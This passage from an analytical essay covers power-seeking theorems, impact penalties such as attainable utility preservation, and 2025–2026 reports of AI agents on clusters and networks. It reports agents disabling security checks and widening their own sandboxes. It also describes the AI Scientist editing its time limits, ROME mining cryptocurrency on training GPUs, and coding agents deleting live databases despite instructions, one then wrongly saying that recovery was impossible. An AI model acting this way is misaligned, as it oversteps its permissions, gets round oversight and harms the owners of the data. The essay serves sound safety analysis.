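The theorems are narrower than the title suggests. They cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and its discussion states that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Gaining power can also be the worse choice. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with power of 3/4 and the alternative to a state with power of 2/3, yet the first route is better for only a third of reward functions. The theorems also assume an exactly optimal policy in a world the agent can fully observe. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended them to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. This makes them a little more applicable, but a language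 model running on a cluster is still far from the conditions that either version assumes.

### The critics' replies

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people tend to conflate when arguing that AI systems will seek power: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, a proof that an agent has some reason to keep its options open doesn't account for any reasons it may have not to.

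Thorstad's second objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the system's designers. They count every arrangement of rewards equally, while real designers try to pick a good one. Turner and colleagues concede this but reply that good rewards may be hard to specify, which may be true but is a separate argument from the theorems. Thorstad also reports a result by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, that if one assumes little about the designers, the tendency holds only for preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow's list does not include computing power, though spare machines are one way of keeping options open.

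Developers reward a model for certain outputs during training, but the model may not end up pursuing that reward. It may learn a different goal, or nothing that could be called a goal. A theorem about the optimal policy for a reward function therefore does not directly describe a model trained with that function. This makes the theorems less useful for predicting how trained models will behave, but it does not make those models safer, since what they learned instead could be better or worse.

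*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) bases its case partly on what language models already understand. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a model does not read an instruction as blindly as Minsky's machine would, but weak evidence about what an agent does with access to a command line. The research agent described in the first section trained a model on a login machine even though it had been told not to.

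Thorstad seems right that the theorems cannot support an argument that AI threatens humanity with extinction. But a cluster owner has a smaller worry, which takes much less of the argument to justify. An agent could take 20 GPUs that nobody offered it if they are useful to it and it has too little reason to leave them alone. Agents have since done similar things, as a later section describes.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Nobody reported that Claude had seized any computers, so the proof evidently did not require it. But Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way, whereas the thought experiment concerns an agent that is left alone with the goal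 and can get more machines. An attempt that August was closer to the thought experiment because Claude worked by itself for about a day and a half, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported. Anthropic announced a better result on a related problem but no proof. Neither case shows what an agent would do if it could take more computing power and had a strong reason to.

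### Goals that leave everything else out

Minsky's machine does damage because its goal covers only a proof. Dario Amodei and colleagues made this a separate research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They warn that a goal covering only one part of the world may in effect make an agent indifferent to the rest, a passage quoted in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). Such an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage, even if it is not especially intelligent and does not want power.

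The obvious remedy, listing what the agent must not do, is incomplete because every action has many effects and nobody can write down all the bad ones beforehand. Someone could change "finish the simulation by Monday" to "finish the simulation by Monday and don't kill other people's jobs", but the agent could still fill the shared disk. If they also prohibit that, it could still use up the group's software licences.

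Another remedy is to penalise all change, but most useful work changes something. Such a penalty also treats pushing a box across the floor much like wedging it permanently in a corner. People usually mind changes that prevent things they might want later, so several researchers tried to measure that effect instead, using what are called impact penalties.

### Attainable utility preservation, worked through

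Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency*, is among the most fully developed of these penalties. The designer gives the agent its task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could do at every auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. It then loses reward in proportion to the difference. In the averaged form from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the reward for taking action a in state s is

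adjusted reward = R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R is the reward for the task, and the sum runs over the N auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The weight λ sets how heavily changes count.

Suppose the agent at University A finds every machine busy. It can queue its simulation and wait, or kill another user's job and start at once. On a well-run cluster it would lack permission to kill the job, but some accounts have it. The designer has chosen three auxiliary goals, and the figures measure how well the agent could do at each.

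| Invented scores | Do nothing | Queue the simulation | Kill the stranger's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's analysis finishes by Monday | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A machine is free for an urgent job today | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| The shared disk has a terabyte free on Monday | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Average change compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Reward for the simulation | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
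| Adjusted reward if λ = 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Without the penalty, the agent kills the job because doing so gives a reward of 1.00, compared with 0.70 for waiting in the queue. When λ is 2, it waits. The two actions tie when λ is 1. When λ is above 14, the agent does best by doing nothing, because the penalty for queueing is larger than the reward.

Killing the job makes it easier to have a machine free today, and the agent loses reward for that too. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when an agent expects its operators to switch it off. Preventing them would greatly increase its ability to reach other goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The penalty therefore discourages the power-seeking described in the earlier argument as well as breakage.

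The first tests used five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a square without permanently pushing a crate into a corner. In another, it had to reach the square without disabling its off-switch. The full version, which planned several steps ahead, passed all five tests with randomly generated auxiliary goals. A simpler version needed only five random goals on the crate level. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to reach one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to reach others.

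Impact penalties gave mixed results in larger worlds. *SafeLife*, a game with billions of possible states, puts the agent among patterns of living cells that it can easily wreck. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that impact penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds that large and changeable. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried a penalty in the game, using a single auxiliary goal. On the task with the most random change, their agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On another task it caused only a quarter fewer side effects than the ordinary agent, and on a third it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. When they raised the penalty's weight, λ, far enough, the agent stopped moving.

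### Why language-model agents seldom work under such a penalty

These results were promising for 2020, but impact penalties have seen little use with the agents that organisations now let into their clusters. One reason is the difficulty of choosing a baseline, the situation with which the agent compares the results of its action. Turner and colleagues tested several in 2019, and each failed in a different way. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it counts every change since then, including changes made by other people. In the tests, such an agent stopped a passing pallet that it should have left alone. On a cluster, where other users' jobs start and finish all day, it would have a reason to interfere with them. If the agent compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it counts preventing an accident as a side effect for as long as the accident stays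 prevented. So one agent saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as in the formula, avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects. An agent that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch because the shutdown would have come a step later. In the paper's illustration, which uses the discount rate from its experiments, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while counting the full effect would give about 250. The agent overcame this by running a perfect model of the world nine steps forward. Nobody has a perfect model of a university network, and the loss of a backup may matter only months later. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the agent already has 50 jobs running, they may fill the disk while it waits.

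Choosing the auxiliary goals is even harder. Without the stranger's analysis in the table, and with λ still at 2, the agent scores 0.55 for queueing and 0.75 for killing the job, so it kills the job. Random goals worked in the grid worlds because a crate stuck in a corner interferes with almost any goal the agent could have there. But a stranger's half-finished analysis may matter only to the stranger. The formula measures what the agent could still achieve, so it counts other people's losses only when they affect one of the agent's auxiliary goals.

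The method also adds training time, because the agent has to learn each auxiliary goal almost as if it were a separate task. In *SafeLife*, one such goal took up 1.1 million of the 5 million training steps, before the agent had begun to learn under the penalty. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) noted that earlier methods had mostly been limited to small grid worlds, where these values take little computation. An open network has far more states, and other people keep changing them. The *SafeLife* agent also gathered its first data by acting at random, which is acceptable in a game but not on a cluster running other people's jobs.

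*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids part of this problem. It keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the learned values with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller language models that review each proposed action. It also adjusts λ after every action instead of fixing it in advance. Each adjustment is η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η is the step size. With η at 0.3 and α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

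Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 coding tasks with a deliberately untrustworthy agent. With the target at 5%, the agent's harmful changes got through on 5.0% of tasks, against 55.0% without the penalty. The share of tasks it solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, barely above the 12.0% it solved when it always took the most cautious option. They add that the method controls a long-run rate and suits rare catastrophes less well. The method also depends on somebody noticing the harm. A late report only delays the correction, but if the stranger never finds out who killed the job, the system counts the action as harmless and lowers λ.

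## AI agents given clusters, spare GPUs and a university network (2025–2026)

While impact penalties were still used mostly in test environments, organisations used language-model agents on shared clusters, on spare GPUs and inside private networks. Some of the results strongly support giving agents this access. The agents also caused unintended trouble, and a study of one Harvard cluster measured much of it.

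### Two factoring records on spare GPUs

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can decrypt the messages. RSA Security published a list of such products in 1991 and challenged people to factor them. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Nobody had factored a larger number on the list, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*.

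Lu used the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers this large. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. With 91, for example, 10² (100) and 3² (9) both leave a remainder of 9. Their difference, 91, equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), so the factors are 7 and 13. Nobody can find such a pair directly for a 260-digit number, so the program collects billions of partial results, called relations, and then searches for a set of them that multiplies out to two squares.

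Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports the GPU time used for each stage of factoring RSA-260. Choosing the polynomials that set up the search took 643 GPU-days, collecting relations took 3,813 and combining them took 467, or about 4,900 in all. Lu priced this at about $414,000, roughly $3.50 per GPU-hour. The main computation lasted about two weeks. If that covers only collecting and combining the relations, an average of about 306 GPUs were running (4,280 ÷ 14). If it also includes choosing the polynomials, the average was about 352.

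That price is what the computing time would have cost on the market. Lu used GPUs that were spare, or free only in fragments that no other work could fill. Using them still cost something, because a modern computer draws far more power when working than when idle, and a data centre also pays to remove the extra heat. Lu's statement that the run had no marginal cost therefore isn't quite true. If each GPU drew 600 watts more at work than at rest and electricity cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour (both figures are assumed), the run would have used about $7,000 of electricity before cooling, so most of the saving would remain.

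Collecting relations suits borrowed machines because it splits into independent pieces. Under an owner-first rule like Condor's, the project loses at most one unfinished piece when an owner takes back a GPU. Clusters also have more unused capacity than their schedulers' records show, because a scheduler usually counts a whole GPU as busy once it has assigned a job to it. Zheng and colleagues found that only 21% of jobs on the Harvard cluster made heavy use of both a GPU's processing power and its memory, and 44% made light use of both.

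Cognition's Devin agents helped Lu write and speed up the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the runs. They started from CADO-NFS, the free software used for the previous record, RSA-250. That computation used 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines over a few months, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on it, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computation (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Lu estimated that the new code made collecting relations about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

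It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from the agents. The GPUs account for some of it, Lu is an experienced factorer, and nobody repeated the work without agents for comparison. Before Lu explained the method, Scientific American reported that the feat seemed to have involved no AI. The mathematics was not new. The agents sped up the engineering, which is also what most researchers want from an agent on a cluster.

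The record lasted about two weeks. Later in September, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit challenge number RSA-896 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 high-end GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,”* (2026). CoinGape's *Anthropic’s Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won’t Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reports that two months later some people took this to mean that Anthropic had broken the 2048-bit keys in everyday use. Weis had said the work did not affect those keys. By Cook's estimate, breaking one would take about ten billion times as much effort as RSA-260. A million GPUs like Lu's would need more than 100,000 years, unless somebody finds a better method.

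Both records are good evidence for lending agents computing time, but weaker evidence for lending the credentials, network routes and data that usually come with it. The number to factor and the original software were both public, so the job needed no private files. One multiplication was enough to check the result, so there was no need to run everything twice as BOINC did. Few research jobs are like this. A simulation can finish on time with a wrong answer that nobody notices for months.

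### Work that has to happen on the machine itself

A better argument for broad access is that an agent can do some work only on an institution's own machines or network. Cognition's *Introducing Devin Outposts* (July 2026) announced a way to run Devin on a customer's own machines, such as a GPU computer in a laboratory or a server inside a private network. The model still runs and plans in Cognition's cloud, and the customer's machine makes only outgoing connections.

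Cognition's main example is a training run that has crashed. An agent on the same machine can read the logs, inspect the saved state, reproduce the crash with the actual drivers and dataset, and restart the run with a fix. An agent confined elsewhere would need copies of all this, and the crash might not happen there. The same applies to a fault that appears only when a program connects to a particular internal database. The agent is useful in these cases because it can reach the data and the network, so removing that access would remove the reason for using it.

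The agent runs without administrator rights but can use the machine's existing code, drivers and internal services. This restricts the changes it can make to the machine more than its access to other systems. Cognition recommends its own managed hosting to most customers and reserves Outposts for teams with substantial experience of running remote machines securely, generally technology companies or small, trusted teams. A university department with one overworked administrator may not belong to that group, even though it is likely to have a GPU computer in the laboratory.

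### Telling agents from people at Harvard

The Harvard study shows what happens when many people make this choice at once on a shared cluster. Zheng and colleagues collected records from 7 July to 1 August 2026, during which 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. The cluster had more than 1,740 machines, 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 GPUs.

Because people and agents shared accounts, the researchers told them apart by tracing each process (a running program) back to the program that started it. They took a full snapshot of the login nodes every five minutes and ran a lighter monitor that checked the process list five times a second. They counted a process as an agent's if it traced back to a known agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex, and as a person's if it traced back to a terminal window with no agent in between. They excluded all other processes.

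The method is sensible, but the true share of agent activity could be higher than the study reports. The monitor missed processes that started and ended between two checks. It would also count an agent as a person, or not at all, if the agent ran on a researcher's laptop and connected from there, or if the monitor did not recognise the agent's program.

Users who ran agents made up 19.5% of those observed but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs, 29.1% of the processor time and 42.7% of the GPU time. Per person, they ran about 5.2 times as many jobs as other users but used only about 1.7 times as much processor time and 3.1 times as much GPU time, so their jobs were evidently smaller on average.

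| Harvard cluster, July 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to check a job, edit and resubmit (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Jobs finished within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Status queries to the scheduler, per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| File-reading and editing commands, per 100 jobs | 432.7 | 15.4 |
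| Jobs sent to the test queue | 1.07% | 0.29% |

The agents issued commands at 20.8 times the rate of the people and kept up that rate through nights and weekends. This ratio exaggerates the difference in work done, although the extra commands still reach the cluster. A person who spends an hour in a text editor has issued one command, while an agent making the same changes may issue dozens, because it uses a separate command to read each part of a file and to make each change.

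Zheng and colleagues also caution that agent users and other users are different populations. Someone who submits one job a month has little reason to install an agent, so the people who install one may already have been the heaviest users. To find out whether agents increase use, a study would have to follow the same people before and after they began using them.

Some of the differences favour the agents. When a job failed because it ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But what the agents learned seldom carried over to later sessions. Of the agent users who had failures, 57% saw at least one recur in the same way on a separate occasion, typically about nine hours later.

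### How harmless requests slow a shared cluster

The agents slowed the cluster down without aiming to, through requests that are harmless one at a time.

The clearest case is status polling. A person who submits a job might do something else until it finishes, but an agent often writes a short loop that checks the job's status with the scheduler, waits briefly and checks again. Each query uses some of the capacity the scheduler needs to place everyone's jobs. Agents add to the load both by submitting more jobs and by checking each one more often. The scheduler gets about 1,870 queries when people submit 1,000 jobs and about 6,360 when agents submit 2,000, which is 3.4 times as many queries for twice as many jobs. Among the heaviest users, agents made up to 14 times as many queries per job as people. Frequent cancellations add to the load, and the cluster's staff had already seen it rise repeatedly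 in this way.

Directory searches have a similar effect on storage. A cluster's file system is built to move large files quickly, from start to finish. An agent that does not know where something is tends to search the whole tree of folders. The storage system has to answer one request to list each folder, and then usually two more for every file in it, to look the file up and to report details such as its size. These details are called metadata, and special servers often handle them for the entire cluster. A search through 100,000 files can therefore cause some 200,000 requests without reading a line of any file. If 50 agents did this at about the same time, the servers would face 10 million requests, and another user's simulation would wait longer just to open its input. (The file and agent counts are invented, and stored copies of recent answers would reduce the total.)

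At Harvard, agents searched folder trees about 7.9 times as often per user as people did. The usual limits don't prevent this because they restrict storage but not metadata requests. A researcher whose simulation slows down as a result has no way to tell why.

Agents also sent a larger share of their jobs to the test queue, which clusters keep for short trials so that users can find mistakes in minutes before committing to a long run. Jobs start sooner there, which attracts anyone who wants a quick result, as agents usually do. If agents send production work there too, the queue fills up and other people's trials have to wait. Zheng and colleagues saw some production work in the test queue, but the difference in shares is weaker evidence of misuse than it looks, because agents run many more genuine trials than people do.

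### Deletions, killed processes and broken rules

Zheng and colleagues also counted commands that can destroy something. The averages below cover only users who issued the command at least once.

| Command | Agents: times issued | Agents: per user | People: times issued | People: per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files without asking | 23,655 (235 users) | 100.7 | 5,458 (306 users) | 17.8 |
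| Kill a process | 5,612 (140 users) | 40.1 | 24 (8 users) | 3.0 |
| Discard unsaved changes to code | 1,726 (209 users) | 8.3 | 141 (31 users) | 4.5 |

These figures count commands, and the study does not report how many caused damage. Most deletions on a cluster remove temporary files that nobody needs. People also stop programs by pressing Ctrl+C, which isn't counted as a command, so part of the gap in killed processes comes from the counting method. An ordinary Unix account can kill only its own processes, but the agent shares the researcher's account, so it can still stop the researcher's work or another agent's.

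Agents sometimes delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, a named slot that an earlier step should have filled. In 3.5% of such deletions, the variable was empty, so the command pointed at the top of the file system. Only file permissions and the command's own safeguards then limited what it could delete, and the files at risk included everything the account could change, even folders that a whole research group shares.

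Agents also broke the cluster's rules. They ran heavy computations on login nodes, used memory-backed storage as working space and stopped the automatic cleanup from deleting their files. When a permission or a security check blocked them, some agents opened files to every user, switched off the check, retried with administrator rights or widened their own sandbox. One agent started a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password. Zheng and colleagues do not say how common most of these breaches were or how often people did the same, and people have long run heavy computations on login nodes. An agent widening its own sandbox is more worrying, because the sandbox was there to contain it.

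The study also found 127 exposed API keys, which are credentials for online services, in about three weeks. If an agent includes a key in a command, other users of the same login node can see it while the command runs, and copies can remain in logs and command histories. Fetching material from outside is also a route for prompt injection, and 77.2% of agent users did this, most often to get code.

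### What a small error rate adds up to

At 3.53 commands a minute, an agent that is active all day issues about 5,080 commands (3.53 × 60 × 24), and 1,000 such agents issue about 5.1 million. Nobody has measured how often an agent's command does harm, but if one in 100,000 did, the 1,000 agents would issue about 51 harmful commands a day.

A thousand people working eight hours at the human rate would issue about 81,600 commands. If they were as careful as the agents, together they would issue slightly less than one harmful command a day. To do no more harm than these people, the agents could make at most one harmful mistake in about 6.2 million commands. An agent can therefore be much more careful than a person and still do more damage in a day, because it issues far more commands.

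The total depends on the assumed rate of harmful commands, falling to about five a day at one in a million and rising to about 508 at one in 10,000. Agents also pause while their jobs run, so few would keep up the full pace all day. The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, but agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistake, as BOINC's machines could when a program had a bug. Most days might pass without trouble, and then a confusing notice about a change to the file system might mislead hundreds of agents in one afternoon.

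### ARTEMIS on a network of 8,000 devices

Narrower access would reduce the damage each harmful command could do. Someone could also watch every agent and stop it before it does harm, but with 1,000 agents at the Harvard rate, that would mean reading 3,530 commands a minute. It is feasible with a handful of agents. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI did it in 2025, when they let agents look for security flaws in a working university network.

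In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professional penetration testers, people whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. The target was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 devices in 12 sections, seven open to the internet and five accessible only from inside. Every tester, human or AI, got an account with a student's permissions.

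The researchers tested several existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight of which worked at once. A separate component checks each finding before submitting it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from three companies. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, to match the time the professionals had.

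The supervision was far stricter than on an ordinary cluster. A member of the research team watched each agent constantly and could stop it by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. Each method would work even if the other two failed. Someone from the university's IT department also watched the network for signs of trouble. The rules prohibited access to any system outside the 12 sections and any action likely to interrupt a service, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts.

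| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

Flaws earned more points if they were serious or took skill to find and exploit. The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third on the number of valid findings alone, so the result does not depend much on the scoring rule. The agents did well partly because they could follow several leads at once. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS assigned another agent to each lead as soon as it appeared. The professionals also gave up on an old server because modern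 browsers would not load its web page, but both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in it without needing a browser.

The lack of a browser hurt ARTEMIS elsewhere. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS could not operate properly. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same system and moved on. It also raised false alarms more often than the professionals did. Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 findings were wrong, as were two of the other version's, while eight of the professionals submitted no wrong findings. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page.

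The mixed version of ARTEMIS, which came second, cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at $60. The lower price in the paper's summary, about $18 an hour, was for the GPT-5 version, which did not do as well. Prices have changed since, and the models in the study are now more than a year old, so current agents would probably find more. Conditions were easier than in a real attack, because the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked.

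Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the permitted network or do anything unsafe. This is reassuring about the supervision, but the agents ran too few commands to show that they rarely go wrong. If the agents inside ARTEMIS worked at the Harvard pace, the two runs together involved fewer than 20,000 commands. If one command in 100,000 were harmful, runs of that size would most likely include none.

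Starting from a student account, every professional found at least one flaw that gave them administrator-level or similar control of a system, even though the university's minimum security standards included monthly scans and prompt patching. This is the more important result for anyone deciding what access to grant, because an agent can also reach whatever the network's flaws allow. An agent with an ordinary task has no reason to look for such flaws unless one would help it finish. An organisation cannot count on the model to refuse to look for them. Two of the existing agents refused the task of finding flaws outright, but ARTEMIS carried it out using the same underlying models.

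The university did benefit, because its staff repaired every flaw before the study came out, including some that a professional would have missed. To get that benefit, a defender has to let the agent see the whole network, because an agent confined to one of the twelve sections cannot find the flaws in the others.

### Neither a ban nor an ordinary account

Zheng and colleagues argue that cluster operators cannot keep agents out for long or continue to treat them as ordinary users. A ban would give up the benefits of agents and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same commands, files and scheduler as people. If agents were treated as ordinary users, the polling, searching and unsafe commands would increase with every researcher who installs an agent.

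The argument about enforcement is a little too strong, because the study itself identified agents by tracing their processes, and MIT CSAIL already kills any agent it finds on its job-submission server. These methods catch agents that run openly on the cluster, but a researcher determined to use one could run it from a laptop, where its activity is harder to recognise. A ban might therefore leave the site with fewer agents and less knowledge of what the rest were doing. It may still be the right decision for a cluster that holds patient records, despite the lost benefits. The case against a ban is strongest for open research clusters like Harvard's.

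There is a case for relying on limits for each user account, which administrators used when researchers overloaded schedulers with badly written scripts, long before they had agents. Zheng and colleagues reply that neither the account nor the process is the right thing to limit, because one account may have several agents working under it and each agent starts a new process for almost every command. A limit low enough to prevent a flood of metadata requests could also stop a legitimate large job. If the system refuses a request without explaining why, the agent may try again and add to the load.

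They propose that clusters treat agents as a distinct kind of user, with rules and services designed for them. The scheduler could notify an agent when its job ends, so the agent would have little reason to poll. Storage systems could slow down an agent that searches heavily and send it a message to combine its requests. Short trials could get priority, within limits. Safety checks would run in a layer beneath the agent, where it cannot bypass them by persuasion.

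Agents could exploit some of these services. If five-minute jobs start first, an agent could jump the queue by splitting a long computation into five-minute pieces and using checkpoints like Condor's to save its progress after each. The scheduler would have to distinguish real trials from pieces of longer jobs, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how it could do so. Any such rule also requires the cluster to know which of its users are agents, which is difficult while agents share accounts with people.

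## Damage done by agents inside the access they were given (2024–2026)

A cluster that could distinguish agents from human users would still have to give the agents accounts, and agents have done a good deal of damage using valid accounts. They have filled disks, deleted live databases and diverted GPUs from their intended work, usually with no attacker involved.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

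In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia presented the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to devise machine learning experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded their time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments run faster. In another run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until somebody intervened. It also once saved a checkpoint after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

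The system needed permission to edit code to do its work, and the code it could edit included the time limit. A limit enforced by a cluster's scheduler would have ended the job regardless of changes to the code. The original paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing", whereas a later account, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), describes a controlled sandbox. The original paper's description fits the events better. The damage was minor, and a student whose jobs kept timing out might well change the same limit, though most would ask first.

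### ROME and the mining traffic

ROME is an experimental agent model that a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Many of ROME's tasks were programming jobs, each run in its own sandbox and checked by tests.

According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining (running computations to earn digital coins). The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The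 traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the model starting the steps that caused it.

The model diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. In one case it also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the filter on incoming traffic. The model did both without being prompted to, and its tasks didn't require either.

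The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. They were side effects, but "instrumental" suggests that the mining served some goal, as in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, and the published evidence doesn't show that. Mining took computing time away from training and did nothing to complete the tasks. The team doesn't report how many episodes there were, how much GPU time the mining used or where the coins went. The timestamps tie the traffic to the model's commands but don't show why the model issued them. Something the model read could have prompted them, since the team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and malicious code often includes mining software.

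Whatever the cause, a score that depends only on passing tests does not discourage a model from using spare GPUs. Amodei and colleagues described this problem in 2016, when they wrote about goals that leave out everything except the task. The sandbox software could limit each task's network access, but the traffic still reached the cloud provider's firewall, so egress control evidently failed before that point. The team responded by writing training examples in which an agent encounters such risks and avoids them, which may well improve the model but does not fix the network rules.

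### Three deletions

Agents routinely delete things, as the Harvard counts showed, and most deletions do no harm. The harmful ones have usually happened when an agent ran a command without first confirming what it would delete.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts such projects. The agent worked on a development version but also had credentials for the live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records that the agent deleted that database during a code freeze, when nobody may change anything, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025).

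Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The only safeguard for the live data had been an instruction to the agent. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when a credential did not match. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live data. The founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed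 Our Production Data* that the same call deleted the volume's backups.

The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, conceded that the steps for creating a token had not made the right choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately.

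Railway restored the data from separate off-site copies, as Crane announced on 27 April in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The programming interface now has the 48-hour delay too, which would have made this deletion only an inconvenience.

The evidence for a third case, from September 2026, is weaker because it comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer asked Claude Code to repair some software using copies and to leave the live files alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. For the last, the agent had to clear out an old test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. The agent followed the pointers and, in 103 seconds, deleted 48,218 live files along with the 7,332 files it was meant to delete. It also destroyed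 the stored history in Git, which tracks versions of code, so the developer could list the missing files but not restore them from that history, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

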